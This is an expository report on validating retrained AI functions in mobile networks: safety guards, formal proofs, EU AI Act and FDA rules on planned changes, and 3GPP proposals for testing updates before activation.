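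Suppose a guard caps the window at *W* = 8 megabits. The sender then never has more than 8 megabits in transit, so its data in the queue cannot exceed that amount either. (This ignores packets that the sender wrongly believes lost and sends again.) If the link carries *C* = 100 megabits per second and has no other traffic, then

queueing delay ≤ *W* / *C* = 8 / 100 s = 80 milliseconds

This calculation does not use the neural network, so the bound would still hold if the manufacturer retrained the network every day or replaced it with random numbers.

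However, the cap also limits throughput on fast links. If an acknowledgement takes at least 40 milliseconds to return, the sender can deliver at most 8 megabits every 40 milliseconds, or 200 megabits per second. On a link of 1 gigabit per second, four fifths of the capacity would go unused, however good the model was. Raising the cap would let the sender use that capacity but weaken the guarantee on slower links.

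The bound on delay also depends on the speed of the link and the number of senders. If a radio link fades from 100 to 20 megabits per second, the same cap permits a delay of 400 milliseconds. Five senders with identical guards can cause the same delay on the original link, even though each stays within its own cap. The proof is still valid in both cases, but its assumption of a faster link or a single sender no longer holds, so the delay can exceed the bound without any learning update.

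Limits on results are harder to enforce than limits on actions, because the guard has to intervene before the limit is reached. Suppose the queueing delay must stay below 100 milliseconds, the checker measures the queue directly, and a reduction in sending takes 40 milliseconds to reach it. If data can arrive at up to twice the link's capacity, the delay can grow by one millisecond every millisecond, so the conventional controller must take over before the delay reaches 60 milliseconds. But if the link's capacity halves at that point, data that would have taken 60 milliseconds to clear now takes 120, and the delay exceeds the limit before any controller can respond.

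Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such assumptions into specifications of what a learned component needs and what its outputs should satisfy. The specifications would cover things like sensor quality, response times and operating conditions, and engineers would version them together with the model and its training data. A component would report degraded operation when an assumption failed. The paper sets out an agenda but does not test it on a telecommunications network. If they are right, someone must periodically check that a guard's assumptions still describe the network, even if the guard itself never changes.

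### Proofs about the learned controller itself

A cap on the window prevents a sender from flooding the network, but it still allows a controller to send almost nothing on an empty link. Ruling this out requires a more elaborate guard or a proof about the neural network.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues attempted the second in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021). They used their tool, whiRL, to check learned controllers for congestion control, video streaming and the scheduling of computing jobs. The congestion controller was Aurora, which adjusts its sending rate according to recent delays and losses. whiRL expresses the neural network's arithmetic as a set of constraints and uses a solver to check whether any input in a given range can produce a forbidden output. For example, engineers might require that a sender with low delay and no losses does not keep reducing its rate. The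 solver either proves that no input in the range violates the requirement or returns an example of a violation. To check several decisions in a row, whiRL links copies of the neural network, one for each step. The researchers proved that the systems met some natural requirements and found concrete scenarios in which they violated others.

These proofs give much more information about the model than a guard's proof does, but each applies only to particular weights. Retraining the controller changes its weights, so the developer has to verify the same requirement again, and the new version may fail it even though the old one passed.

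*Canopy*, a later framework by Yang, Saxena and colleagues, builds verification into training. It uses a technique called abstract interpretation to calculate bounds on the outputs that a range of inputs can produce. It then measures how fully those bounds satisfy the desired property and adds the result to the controller's training reward. Training therefore favours controllers that behave well on the worst inputs as well as on average. In the researchers' experiments, these controllers adapted to varied networks and were more reliable in the worst case than earlier learned controllers.

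Retraining with the same method should make the next version more likely to have the desired property. The old certificate does not cover that version, however, because it was calculated from weights that retraining changes. If a developer fine-tunes the controller on new data without the verification step, the new version is no longer more likely to have the property. A partial score also leaves some inputs without a guarantee.

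Congestion controllers can use fairly small neural networks, which makes such proofs practical. Zheng and colleagues warn that formal verification scales badly when applied directly to large foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. For a network controller built on such a large model, a guard is currently the more realistic way to get a firm guarantee.

### Why accuracy needs a new measurement

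A guard works well when it can judge each action before the equipment carries it out. It can check transmission power just by comparing two numbers, and messages by using a table of which message may follow which. But the guarantee covers only the rules the engineers wrote down. A controller could keep handing a phone back and forth between two cells while sending only permitted messages. Engineers can add a limit on handovers per minute, but they have to foresee the problem first.

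Prediction accuracy does not fit this scheme. To check a predicted beam against the best one, the phone would have to make all the measurements that the prediction is meant to avoid. Required accuracy is also an average over many predictions, so no single prediction can meet or violate it. A retrained model that always chose the weakest permitted beam would never trigger a guard that checked only whether the beam was permitted.

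Handing control to a conventional method limits the damage from forbidden actions, but it does not guarantee good overall performance, even when the guard enforces its limits perfectly. Suppose the conventional method achieves a data rate of 100 units and the learned model achieves 120 whenever the guard accepts its output. If the guard intervenes in 5% of decisions, the average is 119. If an update makes the model exceed its limits in 60% of decisions, the average falls to 108. If the accepted outputs also drop to 70, the average is 88, which is worse than using no AI.

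Engineers could extend the guard to track recent accuracy and switch the model off when accuracy falls too low. For 6G at least, a conventional method should be available to take over, because 3GPP's study requires a design that can also operate without AI. But this is post-activation monitoring, so the guard has to observe enough predictions, including bad ones, before it can distinguish a poor model from bad luck.

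Fixed limits therefore suit controllers in the network better than the AI functions that Release 19 adds to phones. A controller that sets transmission power, antenna angles or sleep times can cause harm with a single action, and operators can rule out many of the dangerous actions with fixed limits. The phone functions mainly make predictions, and their requirements concern the quality of those predictions. RAN4's tests of channel prediction, for example, require a data-rate ratio of 2.2. A guard cannot show that a retrained model still reaches that ratio, so someone has to measure it again, either before the phone uses the new weights or afterwards in the live network.

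## Approving future changes in advance under the law

A manufacturer that retrains a model has to show again that it works well enough, but a full assessment after every update would be slow and expensive. Regulators of other AI products let the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will check them. The provider can then make those changes without a new assessment. The European Union's AI Act contains a rule of this kind, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves similar plans for medical devices. The Act's rule covers very little of the AI in mobile networks, so for most network functions, providers can adopt this approach but are not legally required to.

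### How the AI Act treats a changed system

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets its strictest product requirements for "high-risk" systems. These need a conformity assessment, the legal term for the whole process of showing that a product meets its requirements, covering matters such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Article 3(23) defines which later changes upset that assessment:

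substantial modification = unplanned change AND (compliance affected OR intended purpose altered)

A change is "unplanned" if the provider did not foresee or plan for it in the initial assessment. A planned change is therefore not a substantial modification, however large it is, and neither is an unplanned retraining that does not affect compliance or purpose.

Article 43(4), as published on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only its current user will keep using it. If a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires a detailed description of these changes and of the technical means that keep the system compliant,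 so a statement that the provider will retrain the model from time to time is unlikely to be enough.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that planned changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks. When a new assessment is needed, the Commission's Blue Guide to EU product rules, which Schnurr draws on, lets a manufacturer keep earlier tests of anything the modification did not affect. As with PTCRB's partial retests, this helps only if someone can tell what a change of weights has affected.

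It is often unclear whether an update affects compliance. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The new data are of the same kind, but the tool's performance may shift slightly between demographic groups. A beam predictor that a manufacturer retrains every month could similarly keep its average accuracy while getting worse for passengers on trains. Schnurr wants the Commission's AI Office to publish criteria and lists of examples for such cases, with numerical thresholds where feasible.

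Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs (feedback loops). For example, if a phone measures only the beams that a prediction model recommends, it collects no data about the others. A model retrained on those data will still not recommend the others, even if a new building has made one of them the best choice.

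Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime and to evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. This monitoring duty still applies when a change was planned in advance and therefore needs no new assessment.

None of these provisions affects high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left Articles 3(23), 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 43 and 72 are not in the postponed sections, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed. The Commission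 must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This matters for AI that providers update often, because an update that counts as a significant design change would bring an older system under all the high-risk rules at once. The system would have had no initial assessment under the Act, so its provider would have no list of planned changes to rely on.

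### Which network AI the rules reach

Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes the meaning of that term from an EU directive on critical entities, whose list includes public communications networks, data centres and cloud services. A mobile operator's AI can therefore fall within the category, but the conditions are narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, lists three:

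- The provider must intend the system as a safety component, which in the draft means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- The intended use must concern the management and operation of that infrastructure.
- A government must have designated the organisation using the system as a critical entity.

AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre qualifies, but AI that optimises a network, predicts its load or manages trouble tickets does not. This excludes most controllers that tune base stations.

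The legal status of some energy-saving controllers could still be in doubt. For example, a controller might wrongly switch off the only cell that can carry emergency calls from a mountain valley. The European Union's amendment excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation unrelated to safety, but it also counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The draft guidelines would probably class this controller as network optimisation, although the amendment's wording gives some support for treating it as a safety component.

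AI in regulated products, including radio equipment such as phones and base stations, can also be high-risk. To qualify, the AI must be a safety component or the product itself, and the law must require a third party to assess the product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) do not count risks to the radio spectrum and electromagnetic compatibility when defining a safety component. The July amendment also disregards third-party assessments required only because of such risks.

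Beam prediction, channel prediction and channel compression fall outside the high-risk rules because a failure would normally only slow the connection. A model that limited a phone's transmission power to protect the user's body would have a safety function, but it would probably also fall outside them because, as the European Commission notes, manufacturers may assess the safety of radio equipment themselves.

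The Radio Equipment Directive (2014/53/EU) applies to phones and base stations whether or not they contain AI. It mainly requires that they be safe, electromagnetically compatible and efficient in their use of the spectrum. The manufacturer's technical documentation must identify the software versions that affect compliance. If an independent body has examined and approved the design, the manufacturer must tell that body about modifications that may affect compliance and obtain an additional approval for them. A stricter provision would require equipment to accept only software that has been shown to comply in combination with it, but this applies only to equipment classes that the Commission names in a separate act.

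Schnurr explains that an update can count as maintenance under the Blue Guide if it does not affect compliance. A retrained model that made a phone transmit outside its channel would break the Directive's requirements, but one that only chose poor beams normally would not.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers more network equipment than the AI Act, because it applies to products with digital elements generally. Its definition of substantial modification is similar to the AI Act's, but its requirements concern only cybersecurity. Under draft Commission guidance that Schnurr describes, the test is whether an update opens new routes for attack or makes known risks more likely or more serious. A phone's accuracy in predicting beams after an update remains a matter for 3GPP's specifications, certification schemes and contracts with operators.

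### Assessment at a single point in time

A provider can plan changes in advance only if it can describe them, which is especially hard for AI agents. These systems plan and carry out series of actions through other software with little human involvement, as the language model in the *AgentRAN* experiment did when it retrained and deployed an application on its own. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) builds on legal scholarship which argues that the AI Act assumes discrete products with static risk profiles, and that this assumption does not fit agents well.

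Under both of the Act's assessment routes, the assessor judges a system as the documents describe it at one date. In the first route, internal control, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. In the second, a notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a government, examines them. Notified bodies also carry out periodic audits, but these mainly concern the provider's quality management. For critical infrastructure, the Act prescribes internal control, so the provider approves its own list of future changes.

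Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. A provider that cannot trace how behaviour has changed cannot show that it had planned the change. They set out a twelve-step compliance process and say the provider's basic task is to draw up a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For a network agent, the inventory might list the settings the agent can change, the cells it can reach and the applications it may retrain. The operator could then notice an unlisted action without understanding the model's weights, but would not notice if the agent began to use a listed action badly.

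Draft standard prEN 18286 is meant to turn the Act's rules on quality management into practical requirements. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management to include procedures for handling modifications, and a plan for future changes would become part of a company's routine through these procedures. The draft completed its public enquiry in January 2026. Drafts on risk management and on accuracy and robustness had not reached that stage early in the year, though the European standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. A quality standard can require a company to follow a procedure for updates, but technical requirements such as the accuracy of a beam predictor must be set elsewhere.

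### The FDA's plans for medical devices

Medical devices provide the working precedent. A manufacturer submits what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan with its application to market a device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer can then make the authorised modifications without a new marketing application. The FDA issued its final guidance in December 2024. Baumhardt's *Small Change* (2025) points out that the guidance's title now refers to AI-enabled software in general, not only to machine learning. The August 2025 version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

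Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises what the FDA recommends that a plan contain:

1. a description of the planned modifications
2. the method for developing, validating and implementing them
3. an assessment of their impact

The second part has to explain where new training data will come from, how the manufacturer will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass and how the update will reach users. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how one might affect another. A plan does not let the manufacturer give the device a new medical use. If an update departs from the plan, the manufacturer generally has to consider whether it needs a new application, as it would if it had no plan.

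The FDA's procedure is better than internal control under the AI Act in one respect, because someone other than the manufacturer judges the plan before the first update. The FDA has used it since at least February 2020, when it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future modifications. Such an authorisation is good evidence that a regulator can review a plan in advance, but weaker evidence that updated devices remain safe. Assessing their safety would require knowing how many updates manufacturers made under their plans, how many candidate updates failed the tests and how the released versions performed with patients.

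### A permitted-change plan for a beam predictor

The same three parts would suit an AI function in a phone. Suppose a phone measures eight of a base station's 32 beams, and its model suggests four beams to try. In the original conformance test, the best beam was among the four in 92% of cases. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model several times a year. An invented plan might look like this:

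| Part of the plan | Permitted | Needs a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | New weights in the same model structure | A new structure, more beams or another frequency band |
| Training data | Standard 3GPP channel models; full measurements from the manufacturer's own phones in tested bands | Other companies' data; the model's own predictions used as correct answers |
| Performance floor | Best beam among the four suggestions in at least 90% of cases, and 85% in vehicles | Any lower floor |
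| Test method | 10,000 fresh cases in the laboratory that ran the original test | A different test or pass mark |
| Stopping rule | Up to three candidates per update, for twelve months | Three failures in a row, or the end of the period |

The rule on training data is meant to prevent a feedback loop. In a random 1% of cases, the phone measures all 32 beams, and only these full measurements may enter the training data. They show which beam was best, even when the model would have ignored it.

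The pass mark has to be slightly above the floor, because a model can be lucky. A model with a true success rate of exactly 90% would succeed in 9,000 of 10,000 independent cases on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 30. To limit its chance of passing to about 5%, the laboratory adds 1.645 standard deviations:

pass mark = 9,000 + 1.645 × 30 ≈ 9,050

A model with a true rate of 91% would pass about 96% of the time, and one that still reached 92% would almost always pass. The test is therefore unlikely to reject a manufacturer's good update.

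Vehicles need a separate floor because a large drop in their success rate can have little effect on the overall average. If vehicles make up a tenth of the cases and their success rate falls from 92% to 80% while the rate for other cases stays at 92%, the overall rate drops only to 90.8%. That model would usually pass the overall test.

Without a stopping rule, a manufacturer could keep submitting candidates until one passed by luck. With 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one model at exactly 90% would pass is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With three attempts, it is 14%, and raising the pass mark to 9,064 would bring it back to about 5%. The twelve-month limit forces someone to check whether the test cases still resemble the networks in which people use the phone.

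### Unforeseen changes and long series of updates

The plan deals well with unforeseen changes that are easy to see. If a base station's maker introduces an antenna with 64 beams, a model retrained to choose among them falls outside the permitted scope and needs a new assessment. Changes in the surroundings are harder to catch. The AI Act's definition concerns changes to the AI system itself, so no new assessment is due if an operator adds cells and an unchanged predictor becomes less accurate. In the *RANPilot* experiment, adding just one cell made an anomaly detector fail in most cases. For high-risk systems, the monitoring under Article 72 would have to detect such problems, but the beam predictor's manufacturer would need to write monitoring into the plan.

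A permitted change can also have effects that nobody foresaw. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses the estimates to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The first system's provider makes an update that its plan allows, which improves the estimates for elderly patients. Although both providers have followed the rules, the alarm system may now perform worse because its provider validated it with the old estimates. Something similar could happen if a base station's scheduler had learned from the suggestions of earlier beam predictors. The phone's manufacturer could test updates with several makers' base stations, but not with every combination of software versions.

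A manufacturer might write a very broad plan to avoid surprises. Schnurr notes that providers can choose the scope of the initial assessment strategically, because it determines who has to assess what later. The beam predictor's plan could permit retraining for any frequency band, but the laboratory's evidence would still come only from the bands it had tested. An assessor who accepted the broader wording without further tests would be approving updates for the other bands based on a description alone. The breadth of a plan should therefore depend on which conditions the initial tests covered and whether the tests before each update can cover the rest.

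Many small updates, each permissible on its own, can together produce a version that has little in common with the one a laboratory assessed. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether minor updates have added up to a substantial modification, but warns that this would increase the cost of compliance. The beam predictor's plan partly addresses the problem by keeping the floor at 90% however many updates follow, so small losses in the quantity the laboratory measures cannot accumulate unnoticed. Other quantities could still change, such as battery consumption or how often the phone switches beams. To catch such changes, the laboratory could rerun the complete original test once a year on the version then in use, a modest form of the repeated checks in ETSI's method for continuous audits.

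## Testing every update before it is switched on

A plan like the one for the beam predictor works only if someone tests each new version before people use it. Pre-activation testing extends this requirement to every update, whether or not the manufacturer planned it in advance. It is the only proposal that can stop an inaccurate model before it affects users, because a guard checks only fixed limits and monitoring starts after activation. The drawback is that testing also delays updates that correct faults.

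### From candidate to activation

3GPP has not laid down a test sequence for updated phone functions, but the companies' proposals contain most of the parts. For a beam predictor, the sequence might look like this:

1. The manufacturer finishes training, freezes the candidate's weights and gives the version an identifier.
2. The candidate and the version in use process the same test cases, with separate sets for difficult groups such as passengers in vehicles.
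3. The manufacturer converts the candidate into the format that the phone's chip uses and repeats the test on that chip.
4. A tester tries the phone with the equipment it has to work with, such as base stations from several makers.
5. If the candidate passes, the network may activate it. If it fails, the phone keeps the old version.

The third step is necessary because a phone's chip may not reproduce the developer's calculations exactly. Suppose a model scores two beams at 0.412 and 0.411. A chip that rounds to the nearest 1/128 turns both into 53/128, and the choice between them then depends on something arbitrary, such as their order in memory. A slow chip might also deliver a correct prediction too late. A 3GPP draft from RAN4's early discussions therefore says that validation should take into account the hardware of the phones that will receive the update.

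The last step requires a good older version to return to. 3GPP's *Topic summary for [114bis][127] NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025) records the companies' positions in April 2025 and includes a Nokia proposal that every phone always keep at least one version that has passed conformance testing. Huawei suggested defining a reference model that a phone could switch to if an update turned out worse.

### The proposals in RAN4

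RAN4's first wording, in October 2024, called for "conformance testing" of new or updated models before deployment. The next draft replaced this with "validation", which could mean much less. In April 2025 the moderator, from Ericsson, was still asking whether the option meant a test on the phone or a statement from the manufacturer based on, for example, simulated performance.

At that meeting, the Korea Testing Laboratory wanted the amount of testing to depend on the kind of update. After fine-tuning, a conformance test would cover only the configuration of the functionality. A replacement model trained from scratch, perhaps with a different type of neural network, would need a full test of its functions and its real-world performance. The laboratory reasoned that fine-tuning hardly affects a model's structure. But the requirements concern the model's predictions, and a fine-tuned beam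 predictor could accept every configuration correctly and still choose bad beams.

Ericsson proposed testing each update at the facility that creates it. Developers there have both versions, the data and the tools, so they could test quickly. Companies disagree, however, about whether a manufacturer's own laboratory should do the testing. Ericsson also wanted to discuss "major" and "minor" changes, which it had not yet defined. CAICT had already suggested monitoring for minor updates and fine-tuning, according to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [112][129] NR_AIML_air*. The phone maker vivo doubted that a standard could define the difference between fine-tuning and a model update. A phone could classify its own updates, but vivo questioned whether the result would be useful or objective.

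3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025) records a definition of a major update that Apple offered in August 2025. An update would be major if it changed the model's architecture, introduced a new profile for the radio hardware behind the antenna, or involved a significant shift in the dataset. Major updates would have to pass a test in a laboratory or in a test mode on the phone. This test would also set a "KPI envelope", the range in which the model's performance figures should stay in a given scenario. Minor updates could skip the test but would have to stay within the existing envelope, which monitoring would check.

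Apple's rule is better than the Korea Testing Laboratory's because it counts retraining on very different data as a major update, even if the structure stays the same. It also keeps the envelope fixed through a series of minor updates. However, like the CATT and Qualcomm proposal, it classifies an update before anyone has measured how the update behaves.

By then, RAN4 had agreed to prioritize monitoring over pre-activation testing in its 5G work. As part of that decision, it was to investigate whether monitoring can be reliable and testable for all AI functions. The 6G study reopened the question in November 2025 by leaving both monitoring and pre-activation testing for further study. 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026) lists Nokia's suggested changes to the agreed table. Nokia wanted the test to apply to any "new or updated" functionality, including fine-tuned models, but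 to cover only the AI feature concerned. CAICT, CMCC, Huawei, OPPO and Qualcomm wanted to prioritize monitoring. The rules for major and minor updates remain company proposals.

### Small changes in weights and large changes in behaviour

A small change in a model's weights can cause a large change in its behaviour, which makes it hard to sort updates into major and minor. For example, fine-tuning might change one number in a beam predictor and so raise the score of beam 7 by 0.01 in every case. If beam 7 previously trailed the winning beam by less than 0.01 in a fifth of cases, the update changes a fifth of the model's choices.

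Neural networks can also magnify small changes, because each layer works on the output of the layer before it. If each of ten layers can double a difference in its input, a difference of 0.001 at the start can grow to 0.001 × 2¹⁰, or about 1, at the output.

An update can also change many of a model's weights without changing its behavior. If a developer swaps two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, the weights move to new positions but the model calculates the same result. Reordering a whole layer this way could change nearly every number in the layer's part of the file without changing any predictions.

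A tester therefore has to compare the outputs of the two versions. A different output is not necessarily worse, since two beams with almost equal scores may serve the user equally well. A minor update might be more usefully defined as one that disagrees with the previous version on less than 0.5% of inputs in every important group, such as phones in vehicles. Checking this would require running both versions on test inputs. Classifying an update would then be the first stage of testing, so an update could no longer skip testing altogether by being classified as minor.

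### What the network-side specification requires

For AI in the network itself, 3GPP has already adopted a specification that includes testing. ETSI's *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025), the European edition of 3GPP's TS 28.105, covers base stations, the 5G core network and management systems. It describes a life cycle of training, testing, emulation, deployment and inference, and treats retraining as a form of training. Testing uses data that was not used in training or validation. A model that does not meet expectations must be retrained.

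The specification distinguishes the "producer" of a management service from its "consumer", such as an operator or another management function. A testing service must let an authorised consumer request a test of a model, or of a group of models that work together, and must report how the model performed. If the producer starts tests itself, the consumer can set a policy for them, including a maximum number of test rounds, which serves the same purpose as the stopping rule in the beam predictor's plan. A consumer can also set a policy for loading models, such as a minimum test score.

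These requirements mandate a testing capability, but operators don't have to request a test after every retraining. The consumer sets the pass mark, and the same producer may both train and test a model. An operator that wants a dependable test before activation therefore has to write the pass mark and a rule on testing after retraining into its own policies or contracts.

Emulation means running the model in an imitation of the network before deployment. It is optional, but for controllers it can reveal problems that stored test data cannot. Suppose a retrained energy-saving controller would put a cell into sleep mode at 11 p.m., when the old controller kept it on. Recordings from that night do not show how the neighbouring cells would have handled the extra traffic. An emulator can estimate this if it models the network well. Under the specification, a model should go back for retraining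 if emulation shows that it harms other functions.

A controller that learns by trial and error in the live network is harder to fit into this life cycle. In what the specification calls online mode, one part of the software keeps training the model while another part uses it, so there may be no finished candidate to test. The specification recommends letting the consumer limit the range of settings the controller may explore and state network performance requirements for the training. The limit on settings works much like a guard, but it does not show that each new state of the model is accurate.

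The specification also defines "fine-tuning" differently from the Korea Testing Laboratory. In the specification, fine-tuning narrows a general model to one type of task and produces a new model, while "re-training" produces a new version of the same model, possibly with different parameters. An exemption for fine-tuning would therefore cover different updates depending on which definition applied.

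### "An almost impossible task"

Nokia's standards specialists described thorough testing of updated models before each rollout as "an almost impossible task". As a rough illustration, suppose a manufacturer supports 30 phone models, sends each a new AI model every month, and needs two days for a full test. Testing would take 30 × 12 × 2 = 720 days a year, enough to occupy two test benches almost every day for a single AI function. The number of possible conditions adds to the problem. Apple's list of conditions in April 2025 included antenna layouts, carrier frequencies, user speeds, bandwidths and report sizes. Four values for each of these five would give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

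CATT objected that laboratory tests cannot ensure consistent performance in the field, because updates often adapt a model to a particular environment. A laboratory pass is therefore not proof of good performance everywhere, but a laboratory can still catch a model that fails under ordinary conditions. CATT also said that validation in the field would amount to performance monitoring, but this overlooks the option of running a model in the field without using its output.

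One way to reduce the burden is to use a smaller test, as Nokia later proposed. How small it can be depends on the size of the fault it needs to detect. Suppose a beam predictor normally finds the best beam in 92% of cases and a bad update lowers this to 80%. With 200 independent test cases and a pass mark of 176 correct, the bad version would pass less than 1% of the time, and a version still at 92% would fail only about 2% of the time. Detecting a drop from 92% to 91% takes about 8,400 cases if the good version is to fail, and the bad one to pass, only 5% of the time. A short test before every update can therefore keep badly degraded versions from being switched on, but it will miss small losses in accuracy.

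Recorded inputs can further reduce the amount of testing needed. The early RAN4 draft suggested saving a model's inputs, and if necessary the correct answers, during conformance testing so that testers could later run the old and new versions on the same cases. Suppose the new version fails in 2% of cases where the old one succeeded, and succeeds in 1% where the old one failed. About 3,200 cases are then enough to detect the net loss of one percentage point. Using the same cases reduces the number needed because cases where both versions succeed or both fail no longer add random variation to the comparison.

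When recordings are reused, a developer who sees every test result can gradually adapt the model to them, even unintentionally. Keeping the recordings secret helps only partly, because each pass or failure reveals something about them. The ease.ml/ci system for testing successive models accounts for this by counting the possible sequences of results. Twelve candidates can produce up to 2¹² sequences, and under the system's statistical bound, protecting against all of them takes nearly four times as many cases as a single test. Recordings also become outdated as networks change, and a new model that needs measurements of sixteen beams cannot use recordings of eight. The Korea Testing Laboratory wanted independent data for validating updated models, to detect when a model had adapted too closely to its training data.

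### Shadow mode on the phone

Nokia's specialists instead proposed validating algorithms on the device itself, so that a phone could activate only verified ones. In April 2025 Nokia described a "test-active" state in which the network configures an updated function for testing. The phone could run the old and new versions in parallel or alternate between them. Nokia later added that the network would not have to activate the new version immediately after the test.

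Apple proposed something similar for standby models in August 2025. In February 2026 it extended the idea to updates under the name "shadow mode", in which an updated model runs alongside the active system. Shadow mode is a pre-activation test if the updated model controls nothing until it passes, although the February summary lists it under post-activation testing, probably because it runs in the live network.

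For the beam predictor, both versions would receive the same measurements of eight beams, but the phone would follow only the old version's suggestions. The manufacturer's plan already requires full measurements in 1% of cases, and these would show which version was right. At ten predictions a second, that gives one useful comparison every ten seconds, so one phone would need about nine hours of active use to collect 3,200. A thousand phones could collect as many in about half a minute, but these would be weak evidence about performance at other times of day. Comparisons taken seconds apart on the same phone also tend to be similar, so a good test would spread them over many places and hours.

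Without full measurements, the phone could only compare the new version's output with the old version's. Apple's August proposal allowed the active model's performance to be the standard instead of known correct answers. Comparing outputs would be a weak test, because both versions might make the same mistake and a real improvement would show up as disagreement.

Shadow mode uses extra computing power, memory and battery, and vivo doubted that tests on the phone would capture a model's performance characteristics. Shadow mode also suits prediction better than control. If a shadow controller proposes switching off a cell, the cell stays on, so the test can't show whether congestion would have followed. For channel compression, testing a new encoder also requires a suitable decoder for its output. For beam and channel prediction, a short test on recorded inputs followed by shadow operation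 on a varied sample of phones seems practical and much cheaper than repeating the whole laboratory test.

### Reusing proofs after retraining

Some requirements need a proof because they must hold for every input in a range. The proofs for the congestion controller Aurora, for example, applied only to particular weights, so each retrained version needs a new proof. Researchers have looked for ways to reuse parts of the old proof.

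*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) gives conditions under which an earlier result still holds after fine-tuning. One condition uses the output range that the earlier proof recorded for each layer. A verifier checks whether each retrained layer still maps every value in its recorded input range into its recorded output range. If every layer passes, the earlier result still holds. The verifier can check the layers separately and in parallel, which is easier than analysing the whole network at once.

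An invented controller with two layers shows how this works. Its input *x* lies between 0 and 1, and its output *y* is a transmission power that must not exceed 23 units:

*h* = 0.8*x* + 0.1  and  *y* = 20*h*

The original proof records that *h* stays between 0 and 1 and *y* between 0 and 23. Retraining changes the layers to *h* = 0.85*x* + 0.1 and *y* = 22*h*. The first layer now reaches at most 0.95, and the second reaches at most 22 for any *h* up to 1, so both stay within their recorded ranges and the proof still holds. If retraining had produced *h* = 0.95*x* + 0.1 and left the second layer unchanged, *h* could reach 1.05 and the check would fail. The controller would still be safe, since *y* would not exceed 21, but the verifier would need another argument to show it.

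Cheng and Yan also consider inputs outside the range of the original proof. If engineers know how much the output can change when the input changes, they can bound the output for new inputs close to that range. Cheng and Yan tested their approach on a one-tenth-scale vehicle whose neural network used camera images to choose where to steer.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, reused proofs to verify compressed networks, such as those with rounded or removed weights. This made verification up to 4.1 times as fast. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool that divides a hard verification problem into easier cases. It records which divisions were useful for the old network and starts from them for the updated one. The average speed-up was 2.4 times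 for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. IVAN still proves the property for the new weights, so the guarantee is no weaker.

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, improved on this by examining the cases most likely to contain a violation first. They tested the method on 1,445 problems from 15 networks. It was clearly faster than IVAN when the updated network violated the property, and about as fast when the property held. A pre-activation test that used this method could reject a bad update sooner.

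Network size remains an obstacle. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden neurons and about 13,000 weights. According to 3GPP, RAN4 is considering "less than 1 million parameters" as an example of a simple model for 6G and 1 to 10 million as an example of a complex one. A verifier that runs two to four times as fast will not make up for this difference, although it could make frequent checks practical for small controllers. Such proofs, like a guard, do not replace measuring average accuracy.

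### How losses and errors add up

Even a well-designed test can let a model get worse over a series of updates. If the test allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the version it replaces, ten updates in a row could pass while accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

Comparing every update with the original version would stop the decline at 94%, but it would also let the manufacturer give up later improvements. If the first update raised accuracy to 97%, the next nine could together lose three points without breaking the rule. Comparing each update with the best version approved so far would keep accuracy at 96% or above, while comparing each of the nine with its immediate predecessor would allow accuracy to fall to 88%.

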